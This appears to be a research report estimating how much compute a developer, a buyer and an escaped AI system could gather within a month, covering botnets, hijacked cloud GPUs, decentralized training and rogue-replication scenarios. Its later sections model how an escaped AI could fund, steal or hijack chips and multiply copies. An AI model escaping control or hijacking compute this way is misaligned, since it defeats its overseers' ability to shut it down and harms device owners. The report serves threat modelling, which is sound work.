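The type of device matters even more than the number of devices. A typical cheap TV box has four small processor cores running at about 1.5 billion cycles a second. Each core can do roughly 16 8-bit operations per cycle, so the box can do about 0.1 trillion operations a second, or about one twenty-thousandth of what an H100 can do.

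| Device | 8-bit operations per second | H100e per million devices |
|---|---|---|
| Router or camera | 0.01 trillion | 5 |
| Cheap TV box | 0.1 trillion | 50 |
| PC without a separate GPU | 2 trillion | 1,000 |
| PC with a mid-range GPU | 100 trillion | 50,000 |
| PC with a top gaming GPU | 660 trillion | 330,000 |

The first three rows are rough, since device models differ a lot. Some newer TV boxes have a small AI accelerator that can do about a trillion operations a second, and a million of those would equal about 500 H100e. The row for mid-range GPUs is based on Nvidia's RTX 3060, which can do about 100 trillion operations a second, and the last row is based on its RTX 4090.

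Nvidia advertises the RTX 4060 at 242 trillion AI operations a second, but this assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips half of the numbers in a calculation. Without it, the card does about 121 trillion. The H100's 1,979 trillion is also the figure without sparsity, so using the advertised number for the RTX 4060 would double its value in H100e.

At 50 H100e per million TV boxes, Kimwolf's 1.8 million boxes would supply 90 H100e and XCPE's 1.3 million would supply 65. Renting 65 H100s at $3 an hour each would cost about $4,700 a day. The three million devices in the Justice Department's count would supply between 15 and 150 H100e, depending on how many were TV boxes. Even BadBox 2.0's 10 million devices would have supplied about 500 H100e if all had been on at once.

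Criminals value these botnets for tasks that need many separate internet addresses rather than fast processors. According to XLab, Kimwolf's operators mostly used it to route other people's internet traffic through household connections, and XCPE's customers used theirs for that and for advertising fraud.

PCs supply much more compute each, so errors in counting them matter more. If each PC in Sality could do 2 trillion operations a second, 11 million of them would supply 11,000 H100e, while the 15,000 that were actually connected in August 2026 would supply 15 H100e.

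A more useful case is a modern botnet as big as Sality at its peak. Suppose it has a million PCs, a fifth of them have a mid-range GPU, and a third are on at any time. Its capacity is then

(200,000 × 100 trillion + 800,000 × 2 trillion) ÷ 3 ÷ 1,979 trillion ≈ 3,600 H100e.

This is only 7% of the 50,000 that a million GPU-equipped PCs would supply in theory. More than 90% of this estimate comes from the fifth of the machines that have GPUs, so it depends almost entirely on how common GPUs are among the infected PCs. There is no data on this for any botnet in the table. GPUs were probably less common than average among Sality's PCs, since old malware does best on old machines.

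### Check the result against illicit mining

Cryptocurrency mining offers an independent check, because hijackers can use it to make money from other people's computers. They have tended to mine Monero, which ordinary processors can mine well. Sergio Pastrana and Guillermo Suarez-Tangil studied more than a million malicious mining programs in 2019 and traced at least 4.4% of all Monero to them. A year earlier, the security company Palo Alto Networks estimated that malicious mining had produced 5% of the coins but accounted for only about 2% of the network's computing power at the time.

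In 2025 the Monero network performed about 5 billion hashes a second. An ordinary PC manages about 4,000, so the whole network was equivalent to about 1.25 million PCs running all day. At 2 trillion 8-bit operations a second per PC, that is about 1,300 H100e. If malware still accounted for 4.4% of mining, it was using the equivalent of 55,000 PCs, or about 56 H100e.

The percentage is old, and it may be too low because the researchers counted only the mining they could trace. But even if hijacked machines had done half of all Monero mining, they would have supplied only about 650 H100e.

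Monero's designers made it unsuitable for GPUs, so its mining figures provide almost no evidence about hijacked gaming cards, which make up most of the 3,600 H100e in the example above. The figures do suggest that criminals with a direct financial motive have rarely kept hundreds of thousands of PCs working at full speed. Some may have had the machines but found fraud or selling internet access more profitable.

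### Hijacked data center GPUs

One server with eight H100s has as much 8-bit computing power as 160,000 cheap TV boxes. Reports of hijacked servers rarely include the number or type of chips, but the value of the stolen computing gives a rough idea of how much was taken.

US prosecutors found that over several months in 2021, a man in Nebraska used $3.5 million of cloud computing without paying for it and mined nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency with it. At $3 an hour, $3.5 million pays for 1.2 million H100-hours, or about 230 H100s running continuously for seven months.

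In January 2024 Ukrainian police and Europol announced the arrest of a man suspected of creating more than a million virtual computers on other people's cloud accounts. A virtual computer can be a small, short-lived slice of a server, so a million of them may not amount to much computing. The man had allegedly mined about $2 million of cryptocurrency. If each dollar mined took as much computing as in the Nebraska case, he used about $7 million worth. At today's price, that would have paid for about 140 H100s for two years.

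Stolen access to AI models doesn't count as acquirable compute because the provider still controls the chips. According to a September 2026 Infosecurity Magazine headline, attackers stole an access key from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and used $600,000 of AI credits. If the provider earned as much per dollar of compute as Anthropic did in early 2026, those credits represented about $110,000 of compute, or 220 H100s for a week.

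These cases all suggest a figure of a few hundred H100e, but they exclude unnoticed or unreported thefts. Larger thefts are possible but harder to overlook. Taking 10,000 H100e, about one in every 4,000 running worldwide, would cost the owners $720,000 a day in rent at $3 per H100e per hour, and many of those chips would already have been in use.

AI developers disclosed in 2026 that their agents had broken into outside systems. A highly capable system might therefore do better than the criminals in these cases, most of whom were trying to make money from mining. The upper estimates below allow for it doing about 50 times better, but that figure is a guess.

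Any stolen chip that a cloud company had for rent is already part of the estimate for the rental market.

### What could be running within a month

| Source (H100e) | Day | Week | Month | Range for a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer GPUs lent or rented out | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 500–50,000 |
| Hijacked consumer devices | 50 | 200 | 1,000 | 50–15,000 |
| Hijacked data center GPUs | 50 | 100 | 200 | 10–10,000 |

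These are peak figures, before any discount for small memories, slow home connections and machines that disappear when their owners turn them off.

The estimate for lent devices assumes 100,000 mid-range GPUs within a month, with a range of 10,000 to a million. The central figure is about a third of what Folding@home had at its peak. Few projects would be as popular, but one with money could pay people to join. An actor that still had to build a recruiting website, test its software and set up servers to distribute the work might have almost nothing in the first week.

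About a million hijacked TV boxes would supply 50 H100e. A botnet of that kind can grow within the time limits, since Krebs reports that Kimwolf infected millions of boxes "virtually overnight". The middle figure for a month would need about 280,000 PCs with the hardware mix in the example above, and the high figure would need about four million, four times Sality's peak. The Monero check suggests that the middle figure may be too high for a human criminal.

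This compute would matter little to a frontier developer. Another 5,000 H100e would have increased Anthropic's fleet in the third quarter of 2026 by less than 0.2%. It would matter more to a rogue system with no chips of its own. By the earlier estimate for a large current model, even 1,000 H100e in a data center would be enough for several thousand copies, but these chips would mostly be in people's homes.

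## Discount compute that is scattered, interrupted or short of memory

The usable fraction, the last factor in the formula, depends on what the chips are used for. The same 1,000 H100e can keep almost all their value for one task and have none for another. A developer, or an AI system acting alone, could use extra chips to run separate copies of a model, run small experiments such as training a small model to test an idea, or train one large model. Separate copies mostly need memory. Training a large model also needs fast connections between the chips, and one missing machine can stop all the others.

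### How much memory a model needs

To run at normal speed, a model needs all its parameters in the memory of the chips that run it. The space they take up, in gigabytes (GB), is

**billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8**

*Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes an openly developed model with 535 billion parameters that the research group Open Athena began training in August. The model needs 1,070 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter, or about 268 GB at 4 bits, which usually reduces quality a little. The most common version of the H100 has 80 GB, so the 4-bit model takes at least four of them, and the 16-bit model takes two servers of eight. A single B300, a newer Nvidia chip with 288 GB, could hold the 4-bit model but would have only 20 GB left for the text the model was working on.

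The model uses only 23 billion of its parameters for each token. This design, a "mixture of experts", saves arithmetic but not memory, because the next token may need different parameters. An RTX 3060, the mid-range gaming card in the botnet estimates, has 12 GB of memory, less than a twentieth of what the 4-bit model needs. The card could do the arithmetic for about 2,200 tokens a second, but reading the parameters from a fast disk, at 5 GB a second, would take more than two seconds per token.

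Several devices can share one model, but network delays between them slow it down. NVIDIA (2026) describes running "frontier-class" models across eight of its DGX Spark desktop computers, which have about 1,000 GB of memory between them and are connected by fast local cables. It would take 23 RTX 3060s to hold the 4-bit model, and if they were in different homes, each token would have to pass through all 23. At 20 milliseconds per hop, a copy would produce about two tokens a second, compared with 44 in the earlier data center estimate.

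Training a model takes far more memory than running it. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the chip stores the latest gradients and running averages of past ones as well as the parameters themselves. The table assumes that running a model takes 4 bits (half a byte) per parameter and that a fifth of each device's memory is kept free for other data.

| Device | Memory | Largest model it can run | Largest model it can train |
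|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap TV box | 2 GB | 3 billion parameters | 0.1 billion |
| RTX 3060 gaming card | 12 GB | 19 billion | 0.6 billion |
| RTX 4090 gaming card | 24 GB | 38 billion | 1.2 billion |
| H100 | 80 GB | 130 billion | 4 billion |
| B300 | 288 GB | 460 billion | 14 billion |
| Server with eight H100s | 640 GB | 1,000 billion | 32 billion |

Small models may still be useful for research on large ones. Hall reports that Open Athena's experiments let it predict the performance of models 300 times larger to within 0.2%. But predicting how a known recipe will scale is easier than finding a better recipe, and some ideas only work, or only fail, at large scale.

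Models that fit on small devices are also improving quickly. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) analyzed more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed for a given benchmark score had fallen more than tenfold in a year. If that trend held for a 535-billion-parameter model, a successor with about 50 billion parameters could match it a year later and fit on a 32 GB gaming card.

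That condition is doubtful. The best model on the leaderboard Puri used averaged only 52% across six tests, so the data provide little evidence about abilities at the frontier. Puri also acknowledges that developers may have tuned some models to do well on the tests without making them more useful. And shrinking a model is software progress, so it shouldn't count as extra hardware.

### Why training over the internet is hard

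Separate copies exchange little more than text, so an ordinary home connection is enough once the model is downloaded. At 100 megabits a second, downloading a 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes 20 minutes. The 535-billion-parameter model takes six hours, which is a quarter of the available time if the deadline is a day.

Training is much more demanding. In the simplest method, each machine holds the whole model and works on different text, and after every step the machines exchange updates, meaning the changes to each parameter. For a model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits, one full update is 140 GB. Sending it over a 100-megabit line takes

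140 × 8 ÷ 0.1 = 11,200 seconds, or about three hours.

A 400-gigabit-per-second data center link could transfer the data for one training update in three seconds. Home connections are much slower, and training may take hundreds of thousands of updates, so the delay rules out transferring the data over them at every update. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model this way, over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second, would take 5,000 years.

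Decentralized training, which combines computers in many places, relies on sending much less data. One technique is to let each machine train alone for many steps and then share a single combined update. In one experiment, machines trained for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance. Spread over 500 steps, the three-hour transfer adds about 22 seconds per step.

Another technique is to compress each update. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each machine sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 values, rounded to 2 bits each. It added what it had left out to later updates. This cut the traffic by a factor of 146.

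A model can also be too large for any one participant's computer, in which case each computer can hold a few of the model's layers and pass its intermediate results to the next. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko et al., 2026) calculates that sending one such result for its model, 671 megabits, would take more than three seconds at 200 megabits a second. The model was therefore designed so that these intermediate results would compress a hundredfold without losing information.

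### The largest decentralized runs

Covenant-72B, the largest training run over the internet as of March 2026, trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. An average of 17 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight B200s, for a total of roughly 340 H100e. They trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time, compared with 82% for INTELLECT-1, an earlier run with a 10-billion-parameter model.

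The 94.5% figure probably requires faster connections than the paper's stated limits suggest. The paper gives limits of 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads at each node. After compression, one participant's update is still about 2 GB, so downloading 20 of them at 500 megabits a second would take more than ten minutes. If the limits apply to each GPU instead, the download takes about 80 seconds, which is close to the reported time. A participant with a single 500-megabit line would have spent only about two thirds of the time computing.

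The finished model scored 67% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, slightly better than a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta trained in data centers in 2023. The run took about 5 × 10²³ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. Dean's forecast for a leading model of early 2026 is roughly 8,000 times as large.

A larger model does not always mean a more successful run. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from a decentralized run in 2025, scored 24% on the same test, about the same as guessing. *DiLoCoX* (2025) describes training a 107-billion-parameter model, larger than Covenant-72B, over a 1-gigabit network.

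The best evidence on gaming GPUs comes from Pluralis-8B, which the Agora team trained between May and June 2026. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines helped train the 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. Per unit of theoretical computing power, the run processed 63% as many tokens as an H100 cluster training a similar model.

All the GPUs working at one time, including the team's own, had the combined 16-bit speed of only about 40 H100s. At 63% efficiency, they did the work of 25. The team also required each machine to have a GPU with at least 24 GB of memory, 80 GB of ordinary memory and a 200-megabit connection. Half had more than 500 GB of ordinary memory, so many were probably workstations or servers. Most PCs with an RTX 3060 would have failed the GPU memory requirement, so it would be a mistake to apply the 63% to every gaming PC.

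Training loses more effective compute as it spreads across more sites. Epoch AI cites results in which training at eight sites instead of one had the same effect as dividing the compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase in sites divides it by 1.5 again, 20 sites would divide it by about 1.8 in total and 10,000 sites by about 6, though this is a long extrapolation from small experiments. Epoch AI still expects decentralized training to be technically feasible at frontier scale, and thinks gathering enough chips is the harder problem.

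Some training, such as reinforcement learning, needs much less communication. Copies of a model attempt problems, and the developer trains the model on the best attempts. Scattered machines can generate the attempts and send them back as text, while one data center updates the model. INTELLECT-2 did this with more than 800 machines, and the machines generating attempts used four times as much compute as those doing the training. Much of the scattered compute is as useful for this kind of work as it is for running separate copies.

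### What interruptions cost

Developers protect a long training run by saving checkpoints, which are copies of everything needed to resume it. After an interruption, the run restarts from the last checkpoint and repeats whatever it has lost. On average that is half of the time between checkpoints, so

**share of time lost ≈ T ÷ 2M + c ÷ T + r ÷ M**

where T is the time between checkpoints, M is the average time between interruptions, c is the time needed to save and r is the time needed to restart. The loss is smallest when T = √(2cM). The formula is accurate only when the total loss is fairly small.

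When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 186 minutes. If saving a checkpoint takes one minute and restarting takes ten, the best interval between checkpoints is 19 minutes, and the run would lose about 16% of its time. With hourly checkpoints, it would lose 23%.

Rented spot machines could do about as well. At a reclaim rate of 20% a month, the average machine lasts about five months, and a buyer with 1,000 machines loses one roughly every three and a half hours. If they are all training one model, each loss stops the whole group, and these stops take up about 15% of a large run's time. If they are running separate copies, almost no time is lost because the other 999 carry on.

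Home computers leave too often for this approach. In the Pluralis-8B run, about 61 contributed machines were online at a time and machines left 607 times in roughly five weeks, so the average stay was three and a half days. With 10,000 such machines, one would leave every 30 seconds, and a run that restarted each time would make no progress. Agora instead sends work around missing machines. The run's speed held up well, but partly because the team kept spare capacity in the parts of the model that volunteers were running. GPUs there were busy only 42% to 50% of the time, compared with more than 80% in the parts the team ran itself.

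### Mixed chips and slow links

When a program divides work equally and waits for every chip to finish, all of them run at the pace of the slowest. The usable share is

**number of chips × speed of the slowest ÷ combined speed of all**

When chips get equal shares of work, the slowest chip limits the speed of all the others. A group of 100 RTX 4090s and one RTX 3060 would run at only 15% of its combined speed, so it would be much faster without the RTX 3060. Constantin described Colossus 1 as having mixed chips and slow links to other sites. Equal shares of work there would waste about 17% of the capacity, because each B200 would run no faster than an H100.

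Software can avoid much of this by giving faster chips more work. In tests with a model of about a billion parameters, Avraham and colleagues found that training could tolerate tenfold differences in speed. But the model's layers still have to run in sequence, so the group of machines with the least capacity for its layers limits the speed of the rest.

Slow links cause losses inside data centers too. SkyPilot's *Grace Blackwell needs a new scheduler* says moving a training job from NVLink, Nvidia's fastest connection between chips, to the slower InfiniBand can reduce performance by 43%. SkyPilot sells job-placement software, so it has a reason to choose a striking example. Alibaba's idle GPUs had room for only about a quarter as many large jobs when each job had to stay on one network switch.

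A few very large sites are easier to combine than many small ones. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Such a run would need planning and dedicated fiber links, which a developer could not count on arranging within a month.

### Why H100e understates new chips

The discount can also go the other way. H100e, which Epoch AI calls "an imperfect proxy", misses much of what newer chips do better. In the year to mid-2026, the world's 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, but Epoch AI found that its capacity for agentic inference, meaning running AI agents, grew 4.6-fold. If the older chips performed no better than before, each H100e added during that year provided

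(4.6 − 1) ÷ (2.6 − 1) ≈ 2.3

times as much agentic inference as each H100e already in service.

Agents work with long texts, which need large caches. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, a general request has 8,000 tokens of input and the longest agentic request has 128,000, so the longer request's cache could need about 16 times as much memory. SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations can force operators to move part of the cache to slower memory. An H200 has 141 GB of memory to the H100's 80 GB, and can read it about 40% faster. Nvidia's newer racks link 72 chips closely enough to share one large model, and Blackwell chips can do 4-bit arithmetic faster than the 8-bit arithmetic used to measure H100e.

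Gaming cards can come close to their rated performance when the model is small and the texts are short. An RTX 4090 has a third of an H100's arithmetic speed and about 30% of its memory bandwidth. Its main limitation is that most large models don't fit in its memory.

### Usable fractions by source and task

In the table below, 100% means as much useful work as the same H100e would do on that task in one well-connected data center. Large models have about 500 billion parameters, and small ones fewer than 20 billion. Each cell gives a middle value and a plausible range.

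For training a large model on rented chips, dividing Covenant-72B's 94.5% by 1.8 for 20 sites and taking off 16% for interruptions gives 44%. The middle value is lower, at 30%, because holding a 535-billion-parameter model during training would take at least 14 eight-GPU H100 servers at each site, and some rented groups would be too small. For lent gaming GPUs, the estimate is about 3%, assuming that 5% of the capacity would meet Agora's entry requirements and run at 63% efficiency.

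The two values marked with asterisks rest partly on measurements, and the others are judgments. The values don't account for the time needed to set up chips, which belongs in the share reachable by the deadline, or for computers that are turned off, which the botnet estimate already removes. They also omit the advantage of newer chips for running agents, so the first column may be too low for sources with many new chips.

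| Source | Copies of a large model | Copies of a small model | Small experiments | Training one large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own fleet | 90% (70–100%) | 90% (70–100%) | 90% (70–100%) | 50% (20–80%) |
| Rented data center chips | 70% (40–90%) | 85% (70–95%) | 80% (60–95%) | 30%* (5–50%) |
| Gaming GPUs lent or rented out | 2% (0–20%) | 50% (20–80%) | 20% (5–50%) | 3%* (0–15%) |
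| Hijacked consumer devices | 0% (0–5%) | 25% (5–50%) | 5% (0–20%) | 0% (0–1%) |
| Hijacked data center GPUs | 50% (20–80%) | 70% (40–90%) | 60% (30–80%) | 1% (0–10%) |

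## Add up the sources and test the total

The usable fraction was the last input to the formula. The table below estimates how much compute each of the three actors could add at the end of 2026 to run copies of a large model.

The developer in the table has a fleet of 5 million H100e, roughly what Anthropic would have if its fleet quadrupled during 2026. A quarter of that fleet is already used for the improving system. The buyer is a well-known startup that rents 10,000 H100e and has $2 billion to spend. The escaped system, which is outside its developer's control, starts with 100 H100e and earns or steals $1 million a month. Each multiple is an actor's new total divided by what it started with, so 2× means its compute has doubled.

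| Actor | Deadline | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Day | 320,000 (1.3×) | 970,000 (1.8×) | 2.0 million (2.6×) |
| Developer | Week | 540,000 (1.4×) | 1.4 million (2.1×) | 2.7 million (3.2×) |
| Developer | Month | 850,000 (1.7×) | 1.8 million (2.4×) | 3.1 million (3.5×) |
| Buyer | Day | 2,800 (1.3×) | 17,500 (2.8×) | 66,000 (7.6×) |
| Buyer | Week | 14,000 (2.4×) | 70,000 (8×) | 260,000 (27×) |
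| Buyer | Month | 45,000 (5.5×) | 140,000 (15×) | 490,000 (50×) |
| Escaped system | Day | 10 (1.1×) | 100 (2×) | 2,500 (26×) |
| Escaped system | Week | 40 (1.4×) | 500 (6×) | 8,000 (81×) |
| Escaped system | Month | 100 (2×) | 1,000 (11×) | 17,000 (170×) |

If the inputs are right, the result has about a 5% chance of falling below the low value and about a 5% chance of exceeding the high value. Many of the inputs are guesses, so the real uncertainty is larger.

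### Where the numbers come from

The buyer's middle value for a week shows the whole calculation. Cloud companies have about 10 million H100e that the leading developers don't use. About 10% of it is idle and half of that is for rent, so the share free is 5%. The buyer can have a fifth of this running within a week, and 70% of what it rents is usable for copies of a large model:

**10 million × 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.70 = 70,000 H100e**

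Money doesn't limit this buyer, which would pay about $50 million for the week.

Most of the developer's gain comes from its own fleet. In the middle case, it releases 30% of its chips, which would include idle chips, most of those used for other research and perhaps some that serve free users. It can switch 70% of the released chips to the improving system within a day, 95% within a week and all of them within a month, and 90% are usable. After a month, the system therefore gains 5 million × 0.30 × 1 × 0.90 = 1.35 million H100e. A fleet that quadruples in a year also grows by about 12% a month, which is 600,000 H100e for a fleet of 5 million. If half of the new chips go to the improving system, they add 270,000 usable H100e. Renting adds another 140,000.

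The escaped system's $1 million a month would pay for about 460 H100s. The system might have a tenth of them running within a day and half within a week. If 70% of that capacity is usable, they add 320 H100e by the end of the month. Hijacked data center GPUs add about 100, and so do home GPUs that people lend. Hijacked home devices add nothing in the middle case because a large model doesn't fit on them.

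These figures depend on the task. For training one large model, only 30% of rented chips are usable, which cuts the buyer's 70,000 chips to 30,000.

### Why multiplying the high values exaggerates

A tempting way to get a range for the buyer's week is to multiply all the high inputs together and then all the low ones:

- High: 10 million × 0.15 × 0.40 × 0.90 = 540,000 H100e
- Low: 10 million × 0.025 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 5,000 H100e

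The high result, 540,000 H100e, is 108 times the low one. But if each input has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding its high value, and the inputs are independent, the chance that all three exceed their high values is 1 in 8,000. Other combinations could also produce a total that high, but the overall chance of reaching it would still be only about 1 in 200.

A simulation gives a more realistic range. A computer picks a random value for each input, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The range is the middle 90% of the results. Epoch AI estimates developers' fleets this way.

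The random values should come from skewed distributions. The share of chips for rent could easily be three times the middle estimate, but it can't be less than zero. A lognormal distribution fits well because it makes doubling as likely as halving. The simulation also has to cap every fraction at 100%.

For a product of independent lognormal inputs, a formula gives nearly the same answer without a computer. If f is how many times larger each input's high value is than its middle value, the result's own factor is

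**exp(√((ln f₁)² + (ln f₂)² + (ln f₃)²))**

In the example, the upward factors are 3 for the share free, 2 for the share reachable and 1.29 for the usable fraction. They combine to 3.8, which puts the high value at about 260,000. The downward factors of 2, 4 and 1.75 combine to 5.2, which puts the low value at about 14,000. The high value is now about 20 times the low value. The rental estimates for a day, a week and a month also came from multiplying high values by high values and low values by low values, so the table gives recalculated ranges for them.

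Skewed distributions also have an average well above the median. In the example, the median would be 70,000, but the average would be about 95,000 because a few results are very large. An estimate should therefore be labeled as a median or an average.

Adding the middle values of several uncertain sources can also understate the middle total, and adding their high values can overstate the high total. The escaped system's middle inputs for a month add up to only 520 H100e, but its median total is roughly 1,000, because it has three very uncertain sources and there is a good chance that at least one will be much larger than its middle value. Its high inputs add up to 31,000 H100e, nearly twice the table's 17,000, because the sources are unlikely to all be high together.

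### The inputs that matter most

Changing one input at a time shows which ones deserve more research. For the buyer's week, the results are:

| Input changed | From | To | Result (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share free | 2.5% | 15% | 35,000 to 210,000 |
| Share reachable in a week | 5% | 40% | 17,500 to 140,000 |
| Usable fraction | 40% | 90% | 40,000 to 90,000 |

The reachable share accounts for about half of the uncertainty and the usable fraction for less than a tenth, so asking a few cloud salespeople how fast they can fill a large order would improve the estimate more than precise tests of mixed hardware. The capacity of 10 million H100e is also uncertain, and any error in it changes the result by the same percentage.

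For the developer, the most important input is how much of its fleet management decides to release. Releasing 60% would give the system six times as much compute from the developer's own chips as releasing 10%. The multiple also depends on how much compute the system had before. Gaining 1.4 million H100e in a week would multiply its compute by 3.8 if it started with a tenth of the fleet, but only by 1.6 if it started with half.

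The escaped system's estimate depends mostly on money, which ranges in the table from $30,000 to $30 million a month, a factor of a thousand. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, puts the weights of the top open models at around 1 terabyte (TB). Ten H100s, the low estimate for a day, wouldn't have enough memory to hold even one such model, so the real low end could be zero.

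### Remove double counting and allow for a rush

Counting each chip under whoever controls it prevents most double counting, but an actor also can't spend the same money twice. The escaped system spends its $1 million on data center chips, so the home GPUs in its total have to come from volunteers. Renting 100,000 home GPUs at even five cents an hour each would cost $3.6 million a month.

The inputs also affect one another, which is a harder problem. A fast-improving AI system would probably set off a rush for compute, raising prices, shrinking idle capacity and leading sellers to look more closely at large orders. BCG's *Understanding the New Economics of AI Compute Markets* reports that when Anthropic moved business customers to metered pricing in April, it linked the change to the compute crunch. BCG also thinks the price of using AI models could eventually rise and fall with supply and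 demand, as wholesale electricity prices do.

Suppose that a rush cuts the share free from 5% to 2.5% and the share reachable in a week from 20% to 15%. The buyer then gets

10 million × 0.025 × 0.15 × 0.70 ≈ 26,000 H100e,

which is 63% less than in a calm market. If rents rise by half, the escaped system's monthly budget pays for about 310 H100s instead of 460. The developer loses least because it already controls most of the chips it needs.

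A simulation that draws each input independently will miss this. To allow for a rush, a simulation can first draw the state of the market and then choose the other inputs to match, or it can correlate the inputs. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the buyer's range for a week widens from 14,000–260,000 to about 8,000–390,000. The range of 5,000–540,000 would be right only if all three inputs always moved together.

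Acquiring compute quickly could also expose the escaped system. *Signals in the Noise* lists unusual compute bills and purchases among the signs that could reveal a system outside human control. A system that takes more chips may therefore lose them sooner.

### How long the compute lasts

H100e doesn't measure how long the chips run, so the total should also be given in H100e-weeks. One H100e-week is one H100e running for a week.

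The developer can keep its diverted chips for as long as it is willing to delay other research. If it also cut off paying customers, the lost revenue would push it to reverse this within weeks. The buyer can normally keep its on-demand chips, though not its spot machines, for as long as it pays. Renting 200,000 H100e costs about $100 million a week, so $2 billion would last about 20 weeks.

An escaped system's access to compute depends on how other people react. An owner may notice the extra load, a payment may fail, or investigators may shut down the servers that coordinate a botnet. The evidence on how long these reactions take is mixed. The cloud theft in Nebraska went on for several months, but the Kimwolf botnet shrank sharply after others shut down parts of it.

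If machines arrive and disappear at steady rates, the number running settles at

**machines gained per week × average weeks before loss.**

If each H100e lasts two weeks, an escaped system would have to gain 500 every week to keep 1,000 running. The two-week figure is a guess, and most such systems would presumably lose some machines much sooner.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, describe growth with a similar balance. In their model, agents cooperate to obtain machines for more agents. In each period the population changes by

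**N × (κp − μ)**

where N is its size, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, κ is the number of agents added per existing agent after a success, and μ is the share lost. If a success adds one agent for every two and a tenth are lost each period, the population grows only when p exceeds 20%. Crawley and Tanaka argue that larger groups succeed more often, so a small group could shrink while a large one with the same abilities grows.

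But their model assumes that chips don't run short and that losses don't rise as the population grows. A rush would violate both assumptions. If the share lost doubled to a fifth, p would have to exceed 40%. Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy model and suggest letting both quantities vary with population size, which could create an upper limit on growth as well as a lower one.

The table below uses the middle estimates for each deadline and assumes steady growth between them. After the first month, the developer and the buyer keep what they have. The escaped system gains no more chips and keeps the ones it has for another two weeks on average.

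| Actor | H100e after a month | H100e-weeks in the first month | H100e-weeks in 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1.8 million | 6.3 million | 22 million |
| Buyer | 140,000 | 380,000 | 1.6 million |
| Escaped system | 1,000 | 2,700 | 4,700 |

Multiplying the month's figure by the number of weeks in a month gives the wrong total. For the buyer, it would give 600,000 H100e-weeks, over 50% more than the figure in the table, because most of the buyer's chips arrive late in the month. The gap between actors also widens with duration. After a month, the developer has added about 1,800 times as much compute as the escaped system, and over 13 weeks it gets about 4,600 times as many H100e-weeks.

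### Compare the escaped system with published estimates

In its 2024 essay *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, METR saw no decisive barrier to escaped AI agents multiplying until they could do the work of thousands or millions of people. It suggested they could make hundreds of millions of dollars a year from email fraud. At $3 an hour, $300 million would rent about 11,000 H100s for a year. This is close to the top of the table's one-month range, mainly because the table's high estimate assumes a similar income of $30 million a month. METR set no one-month deadline, so its agents would have time to build up their income.

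The evidence for legal income is weaker. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, less than half the cost of renting an H100 for that week. It also cites a benchmark of freelance work in which a leading agent successfully completed only 2.5% of projects. Both results predate the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do better.

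Qu and colleagues define a self-funding agent as one whose expected income covers all its costs. By the earlier memory estimate, 32 H100s can run 160 copies with short texts. The chips cost $96 an hour, so each copy has to earn 60 cents an hour to pay for them. With texts ten times as long, only 16 copies fit and each has to earn $6 an hour. These amounts seem low for a system as good as a skilled professional, but they don't account for failed jobs or time spent looking for work. To survive, the agents must also start new copies faster than others shut them down.

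*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) gives some idea of how fast self-funding servers could multiply. It simulates file-sharing servers that buy copies of themselves. With income deliberately set above a realistic level, the less cautious servers reproduced at about 3% a day, which would double their number in about 24 days if none were lost. Each server cost €98 a month, while a server with eight H100s costs about $17,000 a month.

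The Rogue Replication Timeline, an alternative version of *AI 2027*, describes a scenario with many more escaped instances, about 100,000 in November 2026 and about a million in early 2027. At five copies per H100, 100,000 instances would need 20,000 H100e and cost $43 million a month to run. With the longer texts, they would need 200,000 H100e and cost $430 million a month.

Even the smaller figure is 20 times the table's middle value for a month. The alternative scenario allows months of growth instead of one, and counts many separate systems instead of one system. Many of its agents also start with money from the people who release them, and a fifth begin with government support. Seventy percent work mainly to earn money, most of which pays for more compute. The world's supply of chips doesn't explain the difference, since Dean's forecast for the original scenario put the world's stock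 at 40 million H100e at the end of 2026, close to the 39 million that may be running.

The scenario's timing already looks too early. In October, Sourbut (2026) wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI agents had broken out of their test environments and into other systems, but that full escape was still hypothetical. Obtaining chips may not be the hardest part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes tests in which two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, did well on tasks related to getting compute but were less consistent on other tasks needed to replicate on their own.

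Some fictional scenarios assume far more compute. *What if Agent-4 breaks out* compares several, including one in which an AI takes over a billion devices, about a thousand times as many as Sality had at its peak. A billion cheap TV boxes would supply 50,000 H100e, while a billion PCs with the hardware mix from the earlier botnet example would supply 3.6 million. Almost none of the compute in either case would be usable for a large model.

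In another of these scenarios, copies of the AI escape but keep working with the original inside its developer, where much more compute is available. This may be the more important case. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR judged that the agents could plausibly have started small unauthorized deployments but couldn't have made them highly resistant to shutdown. It expected such deployments to become substantially more resistant within months.

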